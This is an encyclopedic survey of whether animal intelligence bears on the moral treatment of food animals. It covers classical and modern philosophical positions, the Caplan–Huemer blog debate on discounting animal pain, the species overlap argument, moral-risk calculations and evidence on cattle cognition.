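# Intelligence as a ground for the moral treatment of animals used for food

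## Intelligence, sentience and moral status

Animal ethics is the study of what humans owe other animals. Much of it concerns food, because farming involves enormous numbers of animals. *The Moral Status of Animals*, by Gruen and Monsó in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an estimate of 8 billion a year for the United States alone. One of the oldest ideas in the field, and a popular one outside it, is that an animal's intelligence should help decide how people treat it. On this view, a chimpanzee has a stronger claim to protection than a hen, and discovering that an animal is cleverer than people thought is a reason to treat it better.

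Many people who would never eat a dog eat pork, though it is hard to explain this by differences between the animals' minds. *Thinking Pigs* (Marino and Colvin, 2015) reviewed the research on pig psychology and concluded that pigs are "cognitively complex" and share many traits with animals that people consider intelligent. Farm Sanctuary, an American animal rescue organisation, summarised the review as showing that pigs do as well as dogs, or better, on some tests. This is a limited claim, and the organisation had an interest in the result, since HuffPost reported that one of its own projects paid for the review. Still, people who eat pigs but not dogs need to show either that dogs are much more intelligent or that something other than intelligence justifies the distinction.

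### What the terms mean

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, solve problems, remember and plan. An animal can be good at one of these and poor at another. *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* (Jones, 2022) gives a longer list of what researchers study as animal cognition, including perception, language and "mindreading", which means working out what another creature perceives or wants. No single scale covers all of these abilities. Chickens recognise large numbers of individuals in their pecking order and manoeuvre among them, despite their reputation for low intelligence.

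Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure and fear. It requires very little intelligence. A newborn baby, for example, feels pain and comfort long before it can plan anything. A system can also solve hard problems without being sentient, as a satellite-navigation device does when it finds a route.

A being has moral status when it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Jaworska and Tannenbaum note that nobody needs a reason to cut off a fingernail and throw it away, but doing this to a being with even the lowest moral status would need a justification. At least in theory, a being can also have sentience or moral status without the other. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) denied that dogs have moral status but not that they feel,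 and some environmental philosophers grant moral status to trees, which feel nothing as far as anyone knows.

Reasons to treat an animal well do not always come from its moral status. If hurting a neighbour's dog is wrong only because the dog belongs to the neighbour, the culprit wrongs the neighbour, not the dog. Jaworska and Tannenbaum also set aside reasons that come from special relationships. A parent has an extra reason not to kill their own child, but the child next door has just as high a status. Dog owners could say something similar about their dogs, which may partly explain, without appeal to intelligence, why people treat dogs and pigs differently. It would not explain why people who have never owned a dog object when strangers eat one.

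### Four roles for intelligence

Intelligence might be a condition for having any moral status. If so, nobody could wrong an animal that was not intelligent enough, however much it felt. On a milder view, only the highest tier, called full moral status, requires sophisticated mental capacities, and other beings still have some protection. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan holds a view of this kind. He argues that all sentient beings have some moral status, but that killing a being above a certain level of psychological capacity is worse than killing one below it.

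Intelligence might instead be a multiplier. If a pig and a person suffer equally intense pain for an equally long time, someone who uses intelligence this way might count the person's pain in full and the pig's at half. This is easy to confuse with the claim that pigs feel pain less intensely. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* distinguishes capacity for welfare, which is how well or badly things can go for an animal, from moral status, which is how much a given amount of welfare counts. Either can lead to a smaller number for the pig. Experiments on pigs can provide evidence about their capacity for welfare, but they could not show that a pig's pain, once measured, should count for only half as much as a person's equal pain.

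A third possibility is that intelligence makes killing worse. An animal that looks ahead has plans and expectations, and death destroys them. For this reason, several philosophers who otherwise argue for strong moral protections for animals, including Tom Regan and James Rachels, think death does more harm to beings with foresight. They can hold this view without ranking beings by moral status. If a rabbit loses less by dying than a woman does, rescuers have a stronger reason to save the woman even if she and the rabbit have the same status.

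Finally, intelligence might matter only as evidence of sentience. Nobody can observe sentience directly, so researchers infer it from anatomy and behaviour, and some of that behaviour requires intelligence. An animal that remembers where it was hurt and gives up food to avoid the place acts as though the injury felt bad. On this view, greater intelligence adds nothing to an animal's moral status once there is good evidence that the animal feels. Intelligent behaviour is also much stronger evidence for sentience than failing a puzzle is against it, since newborn babies are sentient and cannot solve puzzles.

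The comparison between pigs and dogs matters to people who think a more intelligent animal's pain counts for more. It hardly matters if intelligence is used only as evidence of sentience, because few people doubt that pigs feel pain.

### Suffering and killing

A view can be strict about how much people may make an animal suffer and permissive about killing it, or the reverse. Jaworska and Tannenbaum mention a position on which there is a moral presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. Gruen and Monsó give the example of a seal that roams the oceans until someone kills it, suddenly and painlessly, to feed a family through a northern winter. The seal had an interest in not suffering, and the hunters respected it. A human explorer killed to feed the same family would certainly also have had an interest in going on living. It is less clear that the seal did, since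 that interest seems to require some thought of the future.

On a farm, confinement and transport raise the question of suffering, and slaughter raises the question of killing. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, can condemn an intensive pig farm and still accept the painless killing of a pig that has lived well, if people would otherwise go hungry. Regan, who defended animal rights, rejected both the farming and the killing. Some philosophers have suggested genetically engineering farm animals so that they cannot feel pain. That would solve the problem if suffering were all that mattered, so anyone who finds the idea appalling presumably thinks that something else is at stake, such as the animal's life or its freedom.

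Intelligence is more clearly relevant to killing than to pain. Being able to plan does not obviously make a burn hurt more, but foresight can add dread. In a New York lawsuit over captive chimpanzees, the scientist Mathias Osvath testified that great apes can suffer over future events, and so find endless confinement worse than an animal with no sense of the future would.

### Four starting points

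The Stoics, a school of Greek and later Roman philosophers, held that justice extends only to rational beings, and that among earthly creatures only humans are rational. They thought justice arises when people extend their attitude towards their own family to everyone like them, and that reason is what makes all humans alike. They also had a practical argument, which Sirkel (2021) sets out as a dilemma in *Porphyry on Justice towards Animals*. If justice covered animals, people would either keep using them and be unjust every day, or stop and lose their way of life. The Stoic Chrysippus thought that the gods had made pigs for slaughter and had mixed soul into their flesh as a kind of salt.

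The source for that remark is *On abstinence from animal food* by the third-century philosopher Porphyry, who thought it ridiculous. He first replies that animals do reason. He argues that they perceive, remember and learn, and that they differ from humans only in degree, just as partridges can fly even though hawks fly higher. He points out that even philosophers who denied reason to animals told a story about a hunting dog that, at a meeting of three roads, rules out two and runs down the third. He also argues that animals feel pain and terror, whereas plants have no sensation and so cannot be hurt in the same way.

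Scholars disagree about how much Porphyry's case relies on the first reply. On the usual reading, he accepts the Stoic rule that justice is for rational beings and counts animals among them. G. Fay Edwards argues that Porphyry was only using the Stoics' own theory against them and did not believe that animals were rational. Sirkel takes a position between these, holding that Porphyry thought animals were rational to some extent but did not think this was why they deserved justice. For Porphyry, justice means not harming anything that does no harm, so it covers a tame ox whether or not the ox can reason.

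Kant came close to the Stoic rule fifteen centuries later. Rational beings are persons and ends in themselves, Kant wrote, while beings without reason have "only a relative value as means" and are things. The philosopher Korsgaard draws attention to an essay in which Kant imagines the first human to grasp this, who informs a sheep that nature made its pelt for human use. Yet Kant did not permit people to do as they liked. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, collects the restrictions: slaughter must be painless, nobody may work an animal beyond its strength, and owners should be grateful to an old horse or dog. Kant even praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a worm back on its leaf after examining it. All of these are duties that people have to themselves. Cruelty wears away a fellow-feeling that morality relies on, and the animal's own interests carry no weight.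 Kant's test is also narrower than intelligence. It asks for the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning about what to do, and a pig that solved every puzzle in the laboratory would still be a thing unless it could do that. (Babies cannot do it either, and on that fact critics build the species overlap argument, that a test strict enough to exclude food animals also excludes some humans.)

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, Kant's contemporary, rejected reason as the test of moral status. He thought the question was "Can they suffer?", whether or not animals can reason or talk. Bentham ate meat, although people now quote the line mostly to argue against it. In the same passage he defended killing animals for food, on the grounds that they have none of our "long-protracted anticipations of future misery" and that the slaughterer usually gives them a quicker death than nature would.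 He saw no reason, however, to allow anyone to torment them. Bentham therefore still treated foresight as relevant to whether killing an animal is wrong.

In the 1970s the Australian philosopher Peter Singer turned Bentham's thought into a general principle of equal consideration, under which equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Giving an animal's pain less weight because the animal is not human is speciesism, a word the campaigner Richard Ryder had coined on the model of racism. Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, because different animals have different interests. Singer thinks that self-conscious beings have interests that merely conscious ones lack, and that death is not very bad for most animals. On his view, intelligence can therefore make some killings worse than others, but equal pain still counts equally.

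### Thresholds and graded views

On a threshold view, animals below a certain line get less protection or none, and all animals at or above it have the same status. On a graded view, an animal's interests count for more the greater its mental capacities, at every level. The two can be combined, with degrees below the line and equality above it. The table compares three imaginary animals that score 4, 5 and 9 out of 10 on whichever capacity matters, with the line at 5. It gives the weight of the same interest in each animal, where 1 is full weight.

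| Capacity score | Threshold | Graded view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Singer uses sentience, rather than intelligence, as the threshold for moral consideration. In his view, a being that cannot feel has no interests to consider, and every being that can feel is owed equal consideration.

The first two rows show the trouble with thresholds. The animals differ by one point, yet one gets everything and the other nothing. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) examines this complaint. Wherever the line goes, some slightly lower score falls short of it, and nobody can say why so small a difference should matter so much. Many philosophers answer that the line is only vague, but the paper argues that vagueness is a different problem. A line is vague when there are borderline cases that no further facts would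 settle, and people can then err on the side of caution. It is arbitrary when there is no good reason to put it at 5 rather than at 4 or 6, and caution does not supply the reason. The paper concludes that thresholds for moral status are arbitrary and that moral theory cannot do without them. It proposes keeping the step at the line small, so that a large difference in status appears only between beings that are far apart.

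Graded views have no such step, but if intelligence sets the weight of everyone's interests, then a brilliant woman has a stronger right not to be killed than her less intelligent brother, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe. Hardly anyone will accept that. The mixed view avoids this problem by giving everyone above the line equal status, but its defenders must again explain why the line is at 5.

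## Does pain count for less in a less intelligent animal? The Caplan–Huemer debate

Anyone who thinks an animal's pain matters less because the animal is less intelligent has to explain why. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, holds this view but thinks it needs no explanation. He accepts that cows feel pain but thinks it matters very little because cows are not intelligent. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, answers that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that the sufferer's intelligence has nothing to do with it. They argued about animals on blogs in October 2016, returned to the subject in 2021, and still disagreed in 2025.

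Caplan and Huemer are both intuitionists, who believe that people can know some moral truths by reflecting on them, without deriving them from anything else. Neither can win by appealing to a general moral theory, so they argue mostly about particular cases.

### Insects and conscience

Caplan opened the debate with "Bugs", posted on the economics site Econlib on 2 October 2016. People kill insects by walking, and indirectly by living in houses, yet he had never heard even a strict vegan condemn this. His "Argument from Conscience" holds that if even a view's most scrupulous advocates do not live by it, they probably do not believe it, and that a view its own advocates do not believe is probably false. If we exclude insects from moral concern, he asked, why not mice and rats, and then cows and pigs?

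Huemer replied on Facebook, and Caplan reposted the reply the next day as *Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (Including Bugs)*. Huemer thought the failings of advocates were poor evidence against their views. By that test, defenders of slavery who knew Thomas Jefferson could have concluded that slavery was probably right, since even Jefferson kept slaves. He also said he had considered the idea that pain is bad only in intelligent beings and did not find it even plausible. Caplan answered on 11 October, in *Reply to Huemer on Ethical Treatment of Animals (including Bugs)*, that Huemer must find it plausible, because he lived in a house and ought to live in a tent if insect pain mattered. On 14 October Caplan added that, by one estimate, American cars alone kill more than 30 trillion insects a year, and that he would much rather drive 10% less than stop eating animal products.

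This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that all pain counts equally and that insects feel pain. It gives less support to the claim about cows. As Huemer pointed out on 23 October, the argument needs two premises: that insects suffer as cows on factory farms do, and that killing insects indiscriminately is still fine. Many people who accept the second do so because they doubt the first. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who thinks insects probably do feel pain, made a related point in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs* (2025). If scientists discovered that every square inch of wall was a conscious being in agony, he argued, it would be silly to reply that building walls must be harmless because everyone had always thought so. People formed that opinion without knowing about the agony.

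### How large a discount?

In a guest post on 13 October, Huemer (2016) granted for the sake of argument that an unintelligent being's pain counts for less, and asked how much less. Using a figure of 50 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, almost all from factory farms, he calculated how many tortured humans would be equally bad. The last row below shows the same calculation with the figure Caplan gave in reply.

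| Weight of a farm animal's pain (equal human pain = 1) | Equivalent number of tortured people, per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 billion |
| 1/10 | 5 billion |
| 1/100 | 500 million |
| 1/1,000 | 50 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | 50,000 |

Huemer went as low as counting animal pain at a thousandth of the weight of human pain. He thought that figure absurdly low, but it still left the meat industry as the worst problem in the world. Caplan thought it was too high. He wrote that if cows gave people no enjoyment, he would in good conscience sacrifice a million of them to save one creature of normal human intelligence. His comparison was about lives, although the question was about pain.

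Even 50,000 amounts to torturing roughly one in every 150,000 people alive, every year, so that the rest can eat meat. Hardly anyone would accept that if the victims were human. Someone who accepts the discount and wants to keep factory farming therefore needs either a much bigger discount or a separate principle that forbids using humans in this way but does not protect animals.

### The shape of the curve

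On 23 October Huemer drew Caplan's view as a graph, with intelligence on the horizontal axis and the badness of a pain of fixed intensity and duration on the vertical axis. The line is almost flat from insects to cows. Somewhere between a typical cow and a typical human it rises about a million-fold, because otherwise the pain of billions of farm animals would outweigh that of a much smaller number of humans. It then becomes almost flat again. If it kept rising steeply, Albert Einstein's headaches would matter vastly more than other people's, and aliens much more intelligent than Einstein would be allowed to torture humans for minor amusement. Caplan had already said that Einstein may not murder his secretary. On 27 October he wrote on Econlib that the graph accurately described his view.

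An example with invented numbers shows why no simpler curve fits Caplan's view. Suppose a cow scores 10 for intelligence, a person with a mild learning disability 70, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 160, and the ordinary person's pain has a weight of 1. Caplan's view requires a weight of about a millionth for the cow's pain and roughly equal weights for the pain of the three humans.

| Curve | Cow (10) | Person at 70 | Ordinary person (100) | Einstein (160) |
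|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: score ÷ 100 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Steep curve: (score ÷ 100)⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.12 | 1 | 17 |
| Huemer's graph | 0.000001 | about 1 | 1 | about 1 |

If the importance of pain rises in a straight line with intelligence, a cow's pain matters far too much for Caplan. A steep curve gives the cow's pain the low weight he wants, but people's pain no longer counts equally, since Einstein's headache becomes 17 times as bad as an ordinary person's.

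Other formulas have the same problem. A curve that gets steeper all the way lies below the straight line from the cow to the ordinary person and above that line's continuation beyond 100, so the person at 70 has a weight of at most 0.67 and Einstein at least 1.67. A curve that starts at zero or higher and gets less steep all the way gives the cow at least 0.1, which is a hundred thousand times too much. To fit both verdicts, a curve has to get steeper and then flatter. Rounding off its corners would make it smooth, but it would still be flat, then steep, then flat. A few broad ranks of status, like those the philosopher Shelly Kagan proposes, also have flat stretches and raise the same question of why the steps fall where they do.

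All this depends on the intelligence scale, and several of Huemer's readers objected to it. One, who signs as gwern, argued that Einstein and a random human are almost identical in intelligence compared with a cow. People can repeat about four digits backwards on average, and a genius might manage a few more, but not hundreds. If humans bunch together like this, the second flat stretch needs no special explanation. On 27 October, Caplan similarly suggested that the gap between cows and people might be so enormous that even a straight line would work. It would work if a cow scored 1, an ordinary person 1,000,000 and Einstein 1,000,050.

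The straight-line view, however, requires a person to be about a million times as intelligent as a cow, and David Friedman, another reader, asked what that could mean. Caplan noted that cows and insects would both score zero on an IQ test, and a reader called Derek Conyngham replied that a baby would too. Intelligence also consists of several abilities, and in some of them the gap between people and animals is nowhere near a million to one. A hen that recognises the members of her flock is worse than a person at remembering individuals, but not a million times worse. The straight-line view also implies that Huemer's aliens could discount human pain, if they were intelligent enough.

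Huemer suspected that bias explained the curve better than Caplan's reasons did. The upturn comes just above the intelligence of the animals people like to eat and just below that of the least intelligent people whose interests they respect. He compared it to a slave-owner's theory on which a person's importance drops suddenly at a skin colour slightly darker than a suntanned European's. Caplan replied that mental traits affect moral value and physical ones do not, and that he had tried to correct for bias and kept getting the same answer. The analogy is unfair in one respect, because intelligence is a far more plausible basis for moral value than skin colour. But Huemer's suspicion is mainly about where the upturn comes, which Caplan's distinction does not explain.

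Huemer also offered a rival theory of why cows' pain could count for less. Pain is less bad when someone is less conscious of it, as when a person is distracted from a headache, and less intelligent animals may be less conscious in general. On this theory the cow suffers less, but equal suffering is still equally bad. Huemer did not believe this effect could make a million-fold difference, and Caplan doubted that it made any, since a simple mind might attend to its pain more closely than an intelligent mind that wanders.

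### Three replies, and a premise

The debate resumed with Huemer's textbook *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*. In its chapter on animals, Huemer gives three replies to the defence that people may torture animals because people are intelligent and animals are not. First, the defence is a non sequitur, since it gives no reason why intelligence should make a pain worse. Second, it would permit torturing babies for fun, since they are unintelligent too. Third, it would permit torturing cognitively disabled people for fun.

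Caplan answered on Econlib on 13 July 2021. In response to the first reply, he said that the greater importance of intelligent beings' suffering is a basic moral premise, not a deduction, and that most people find it intuitive. As an example, he said that *Star Wars* audiences think it is wrong to kill Ewoks, which are intelligent aliens, but that killing Banthas, which are alien livestock, doesn't matter much.

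Huemer responded before the end of September. He agreed that adding the premise makes the argument valid, but called it arbitrary, like holding that pain is bad only in those who can solve differential equations. He added that the *Star Wars* example is about killing, and that fans might feel differently about torturing a Bantha. He also borrowed a case from the philosopher David Barnett in which two people have equally painful headaches and there is one aspirin. Nobody thinks the person with the higher IQ should get it because that person's pain is worse.

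The aspirin case is not an objection to Caplan's actual view, because both people are on the upper flat part of the graph. Huemer's other case is harder for Caplan to answer. A hospital has run out of anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist offers a drug that leaves the patient in full agony during surgery but temporarily too stupid for the agony to be bad. No one would feel reassured by this offer. Caplan could say that the patient still counts as an intelligent being because the intelligence will come back, but he could not say this of a person whose mind is failing permanently. A reader of Caplan's later posts proposed imagining oneself getting progressively stupider and asking whether one's pain would stop mattering at some point.

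In a last rejoinder on Econlib, on 5 October 2021, Caplan declared a severe impasse. He asked Huemer to imagine arguing with a believer in plant rights who dismisses the capacity for pain as an arbitrary difference. To Caplan, the gap between humans and other animals is almost as obvious as the gap between animals and plants is to Huemer. The comparison conveys his view well, but a defender of animals can explain that plants are different because, as far as anyone knows, they cannot feel pain. In *Ethics and Insecticide*, published in 2025 on his newsletter Bet On It, Caplan said that Huemer's graph still summed up his view, and that at least two friends had found his arguments so bad that they converted to the other side. In *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*, he made the fair point that nobody can prove a foundational moral premise, and that people can only weigh how plausible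 the premise and its consequences are.

### The species overlap argument

Huemer's second and third replies are about consequences, and both are instances of the species overlap argument. Against an intelligence threshold, that argument is as follows.

1. Suppose that pain matters very little in any being whose intelligence is below some level.
2. To leave out pigs, cows and chickens, the level must be higher than the most intelligent of them.
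3. Some humans are below that level, including newborn babies and some people with profound cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia.
4. So pain matters very little in those humans, and people may hurt them badly for benefits as small as the pleasure of eating meat.
5. That is false.
6. So no such threshold is correct.

The argument shows that someone who protects a baby and not a pig must be relying on something other than current intelligence. It does not prove that the pig matters as much as the baby. A graded view with no cutoff has the same problem, because it gives a low weight to anyone whose intelligence is low enough, including a baby.

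Caplan disputes step 3. He says that intelligence is roughly the ability to learn, and that a baby goes from no languages to one in a couple of years. As a fallback, he adds a second premise: the suffering of beings who will normally develop intelligence also matters a great deal, though probably less than that of beings who already have it. Huemer replies that rats learn mazes faster than babies do. He finds the second premise even stranger than the first, because it makes the badness of a pain today depend on what usually happens later to other beings of the same sort. Without the word "normally", the premise would not cover a baby with a fatal illness, so it protects that baby because of what other babies will become.

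Caplan says that most disabled people are far more intelligent than almost any animal, and that people do consider euthanasia when a human has been reduced to an animal's level. But people consider euthanasia for the patient's own good, so that doesn't justify hurting the patient for a trivial benefit. Huemer described meeting a colleague's sister who could not talk and seemed less competent than a typical adult animal, and asked whether it would have been permissible to torture her for some minor advantage.

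### Root capacities

Hsiao (2015), in *In Defense of Eating Meat*, argues more systematically that the moral community includes all humans and no animals. He accepts that animals feel pain and that pain is bad for them, as rust is bad for a car, but denies that it is morally bad. He reasons that a community is based on something its members share. Morality is a code for guiding free action, so members of the moral community share rational agency, the capacity to understand reasons and act on them, which animals lack. He concludes that the moral interest in human nutrition overrides an animal's non-moral interest in avoiding pain. He does not defend every current farming practice, and thinks that inflicting more harm than nutrition requires is cruel and therefore wrong.

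Babies do not have rational agency either, so Hsiao distinguishes a capacity from its development. He imagines levels from C6, a fully developed capacity for reason, down to C0, the "root" capacity that comes with having a human nature. He argues that moral status cannot require C6, because sleeping people still have moral status, or C5, because people in temporary comas do too. Any level above C0 would be an arbitrary cutoff, he says, so moral status must rest on C0, which every human has, however disabled.

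*In Defense of Eating Vegan* (Bruers, 2015), a reply in the same journal, objects that scientists can test whether someone feels pain or can reason, but nobody can test for an undeveloped root capacity, any more than for a soul. It is also unclear why the capacity should come with being human rather than with belonging to a larger biological group. Humans are also primates, mammals and chordates, a group that includes fish. If every human has a root capacity to reason because humans typically can, then every chordate has a root capacity to breathe under water, and humans are disabled chordates, though they would still drown. Bruers considers defining the capacity by ancestry instead, so that a disabled person has it because their parents could reason, but then the person's protection depends on luck in their ancestors.

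A defender of Hsiao could answer the underwater example by saying that species is a more natural grouping than phylum for explaining what an organism will develop into. But the ladder also has a weakness that does not depend on biology. A sleeper's brain still contains everything needed for reasoning, and a patient in a temporary coma will recover. Those facts explain why both keep their moral status, but neither holds for a person whose brain never formed the relevant structures, so these cases give no reason to take the last step down to C0. Hsiao is right that his conclusion about animals would hold even if he were wrong about which level of the capacity matters, but in that case some humans, like pigs, may fall outside the moral community.

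### Species membership, or accepting the conclusion

A blunter response is to consider the species and ignore the individual. The philosopher Tibor Machan compared disabled people to broken chairs, which are still chairs even though they are no good to sit on. In *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, which Huemer was writing in late 2017, a meat-eating student called M tries this move against a vegetarian called V. M proposes that the badness of a pain depends on the average intelligence of the sufferer's species. V asks whether it would be permissible to torture V if so many profoundly disabled people were born that the human average fell below the line. M then switches to a rule that uses whichever is higher, the individual's intelligence or the species' average. M has no reason for this rule except that it gives the answers M wants.

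Someone can also say that being human matters in itself, whatever the average intelligence of the species. This position is coherent, and many people probably hold it, but it abandons intelligence as the ground for moral treatment. If being human is what counts, neither a pig that is cleverer than a dog nor a chimpanzee would have greater moral standing because of its intelligence.

The remaining option is to accept step 4. Caplan does so in an extreme case. In his reply of 11 October 2016 on Bet On It, he says that a creature that looked human but had the mind of a bug could be treated like a bug. This is consistent, and few people would find it very troubling, perhaps because they doubt that such a creature would feel anything. The hard case is a human with the mind of a pig, who certainly would have feelings. Adelstein presses this case in *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, and argues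 that even if some threshold exists, cows, pigs and chickens are probably above it. Most people think it monstrous to burn live cats for fuel, so they do not believe that suffering at that level of intelligence is negligible.

### What intelligence is relevant to

James Rachels made a point in *Created from Animals* (1990) that explains why Caplan's premise sounds odd to so many people. He argued that whether a difference between two individuals justifies treating them differently depends on the treatment. A law school may admit one applicant and reject another because the first has better grades, and a doctor may give one patient penicillin and another a plaster cast because the first has an infection and the second a broken arm. Neither reason would justify the other decision. No trait is relevant to every kind of treatment, so it makes little sense to ask whether intelligence matters morally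 without asking what treatment is in question. Being able to read is relevant to a place at university, but it is hard to see how it is relevant to being kicked, which is bad for the victim because it hurts.

The same point applies to Hsiao. He quotes the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who argues that rationality bears on whether a being is a moral agent, with duties, and that nobody has shown it to bear on whether a being can be wronged. Hsiao denies that these are separate questions, since he thinks only beings with some capacity for agency can be wronged. Bruers allows that someone could treat moral agents and beings that can be wronged as one group for simplicity, but sees no logical reason why they should be the same.

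In the *Dialogues*, V uses a similar distinction to avoid saying that pigs and people matter equally in every way. If a driver with failed brakes must hit a child or a pig, V says to hit the pig. Human lives contain complex goods such as friendship, understanding and achievement, so losing a human life may be worse than losing a pig's (a claim about killing, which needs its own argument). But when a shopper chooses between pork and beans, none of these goods are at stake, only the pleasure of a taste against the pig's pain.

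Caplan could still insist, as a basic fact, that intelligence is relevant to how much pain matters, and Rachels's examples do not refute that. But with the grades and the penicillin, anyone can say what connects the trait to the treatment, and Caplan's claim lacks such an explanation. Intelligence can also affect how much an animal suffers, through dread or boredom, and it may increase or reduce the suffering. A person who knows that an injection will be over in a second may suffer less from it than a dog that has no idea what is happening.

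### Moral risk

Huemer also has an argument for readers who still think Caplan is right, which V puts to M in the *Dialogues*. An action can be wrong because of the harm it might cause. Firing a gun into the air is wrong even though the bullet will probably hit nobody. How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how good the reason is for taking the risk. It is acceptable to drive to work, even though the driver might kill someone, but not to keep a nuclear bomb in the basement, even if the bomb is much less likely to go off than the driver is to crash.

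M admits to being only 99% certain. The *Dialogues* put the number of land animals slaughtered each year at 56 billion. Multiplying each theory's verdict by its probability gives the expected harm, in units of one person tortured and killed:

- Peter Singer's equal consideration, at 1%: 0.01 × 56 billion = 560 million.
- A million-fold discount, at 99%: 0.99 × 56,000 = 55,440.

The total is about 560 million, and nearly all of it comes from Singer's view, which M thinks is almost certainly false. If that view has one chance in a thousand of being true, it still contributes 56 million. M would have to be about 99.9999% sure that it is false to reduce its contribution to 56,000. V thinks nobody could be that sure of a view that needs a threshold, a million-fold jump, a levelling-off afterwards and a special rule for species, all without explanation.

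One problem with the method is that it assumes badness according to different moral theories can be measured on a single scale, which is not obvious. Another is that it lets tiny probabilities dominate when the numbers are large enough, and the numbers are largest for insects. In the 2025 conversation between Adelstein and Huemer, in *Ethics and Insecticide*, Adelstein used a conservative estimate that 300 billion insects die every second. If there is a 1% chance that they are conscious, and then a 1% chance that they are 1% as conscious as humans, the expected harm is like that of 300,000 human deaths a second (300 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Huemer was no longer completely sure that insects feel nothing, and he conceded that a small probability of something hugely important may have to be taken into account.

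So the risk argument may bring back Caplan's original challenge about bugs. Huemer's third condition, the strength of the reason for taking the risk, partly answers it, since giving up factory-farmed meat is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up roads and houses. It is also unclear how to help insects. Adelstein believes that most insects die young and painfully, and that it would be better if fewer of them were born, while Huemer said he did not know whether their lives were good or bad on balance. Someone worried about insects could not tell whether to save them or prevent their births. With hens and pigs in cages too small to turn round in, the uncertainty is only about how much their suffering matters.

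## Does foresight make killing worse? The case of cattle

Caplan and Huemer argued about pain. A farmer could avoid that argument by keeping cattle well and killing them painlessly, and many people who dislike factory farms think this would make beef acceptable. McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, calls the practice "benign carnivorism". Suppose a cow spends two years on good pasture with her herd, and then someone kills her so quickly that she notices nothing. She would otherwise have had about fourteen more good years. Nobody caused her pain, so anyone who objects has to say what she lost, and whether it matters that she never thought about those years.

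Cattle are a hard test because few people think they are clever. The American philosopher Gary Comstock chose them over pigs for this reason in *Concerning Cattle*. If intelligence matters, the case against eating beef should be harder to make than the case against eating pork. He asks whether cattle feel pain, have conscious desires and are self-conscious. For pain and desire, he looks first at their behaviour and then at their brains. For self-consciousness, he relies mainly on behaviour.

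### What cattle feel, want and remember

Few ranchers or vets doubt that cattle feel pain. After castration, calves lick the wound and their stress hormones rise. Cattle also learn to avoid whatever hurt them. In one experiment on castration with rubber rings, researchers began putting three rings on calves instead of the usual one, but stopped at once because the animals were in such distress.

Behaviour alone does not show that cattle feel pain, since even a headless cockroach will pull its legs away from an electrified bath. Comstock draws on pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people know that they are injured but do not mind. In the human brain, a lateral pathway carries information about where an injury is and how bad it is, and a medial pathway, which runs up to the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, makes the pain unpleasant. In asymbolia only the lateral pathway seems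 to work. If cattle had no medial pathway, a calf could bawl under the branding iron without feeling anything bad, but cattle have both. Nobody has repeated on cattle the experiments in which damage to part of the cortex reduces other mammals' pain, so the conclusion that cattle find pain unpleasant rests on a fairly safe inference from related species.

Desire matters more for painless killing, because a death that doesn't hurt can still leave a desire unsatisfied. Comstock relies heavily on reversal learning, in which an experimenter rewards one choice until the animal has learned it, then rewards the opposite choice. An animal that switches has dropped a strategy that stopped working. In one study, fifteen-month-old heifers and older cows chose between two feeders, only one of which held food. After five days, 95% of heifers and 54% of cows chose correctly, and when the food moved to the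 other side, 85% of heifers and 31% of cows followed it. The older cows had better memories, though. Six weeks later, 77% of them still went to the original feeder, against 46% of the heifers. Trial and error could produce some of this switching, so it is weaker evidence of deliberation than Comstock suggests.

Growing up with other cattle greatly improves calves' performance on a reversal task. Seven of eight calves raised with other cattle mastered the task, compared with one of seven raised alone. An animal's score therefore partly reflects how the farmer raised it. This is a problem for the view that intelligence should decide how well farmers must treat their animals, since a farmer could lower the standard he has to meet by keeping calves in solitary crates.

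How long a cow remembers something depends on the task. Japanese Black cows learned in a day that a plastic washtub held feed, and still remembered a year later. Heifers searching a maze remembered where the grain was for up to eight hours but did much worse after twelve.

Foresight is harder to test. Comstock (2019), in *Bovine Prospection, the Mesocorticolimbic Pathways, and Neuroethics*, analyses an online video of a Holstein cow he calls Betsy. A farmhand throws a tub of feed in front of a stall two along from hers, out of her reach. She opens her own lock with a horn, backs out, and opens her neighbour's lock with her tongue. After the neighbour leaves, Betsy frees the next cow the same way, walks into the empty stall and pulls the tub towards her. The sequence takes at least twenty seconds. Comstock thinks reflex cannot explain it, because she had to stop pushing and try something else.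 He also sees no reason to think she was telling herself a story about her future. He concludes that cattle have a capacity between the two, which lets them pursue a goal some dozens of seconds ahead. One video cannot show how Betsy learned to work the locks, but her behaviour fits the experiments.

Anatomy is weaker evidence of desire in cattle than of pain. In *Concerning Cattle*, Comstock wrote that cattle have the brain structures that support wanting and reward in humans. By 2019 he was more cautious. He knew of no functional brain-imaging studies of cows, and his diagrams of where their beliefs and desires might show up in the brain were predictions. A neuroscientist he consulted told him that few people were interested in the subject.

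A study at Cambridge in 2004 suggests that heifers enjoy learning. Those who could open a gate to food by pressing the right button became excited as they got better at it. Their hearts beat faster, and some jumped, bucked and galloped. Comstock thinks they took pride in what they had done, but admits that this is controversial. A heifer could be excited that the gate opens sooner without thinking about her own part in it.

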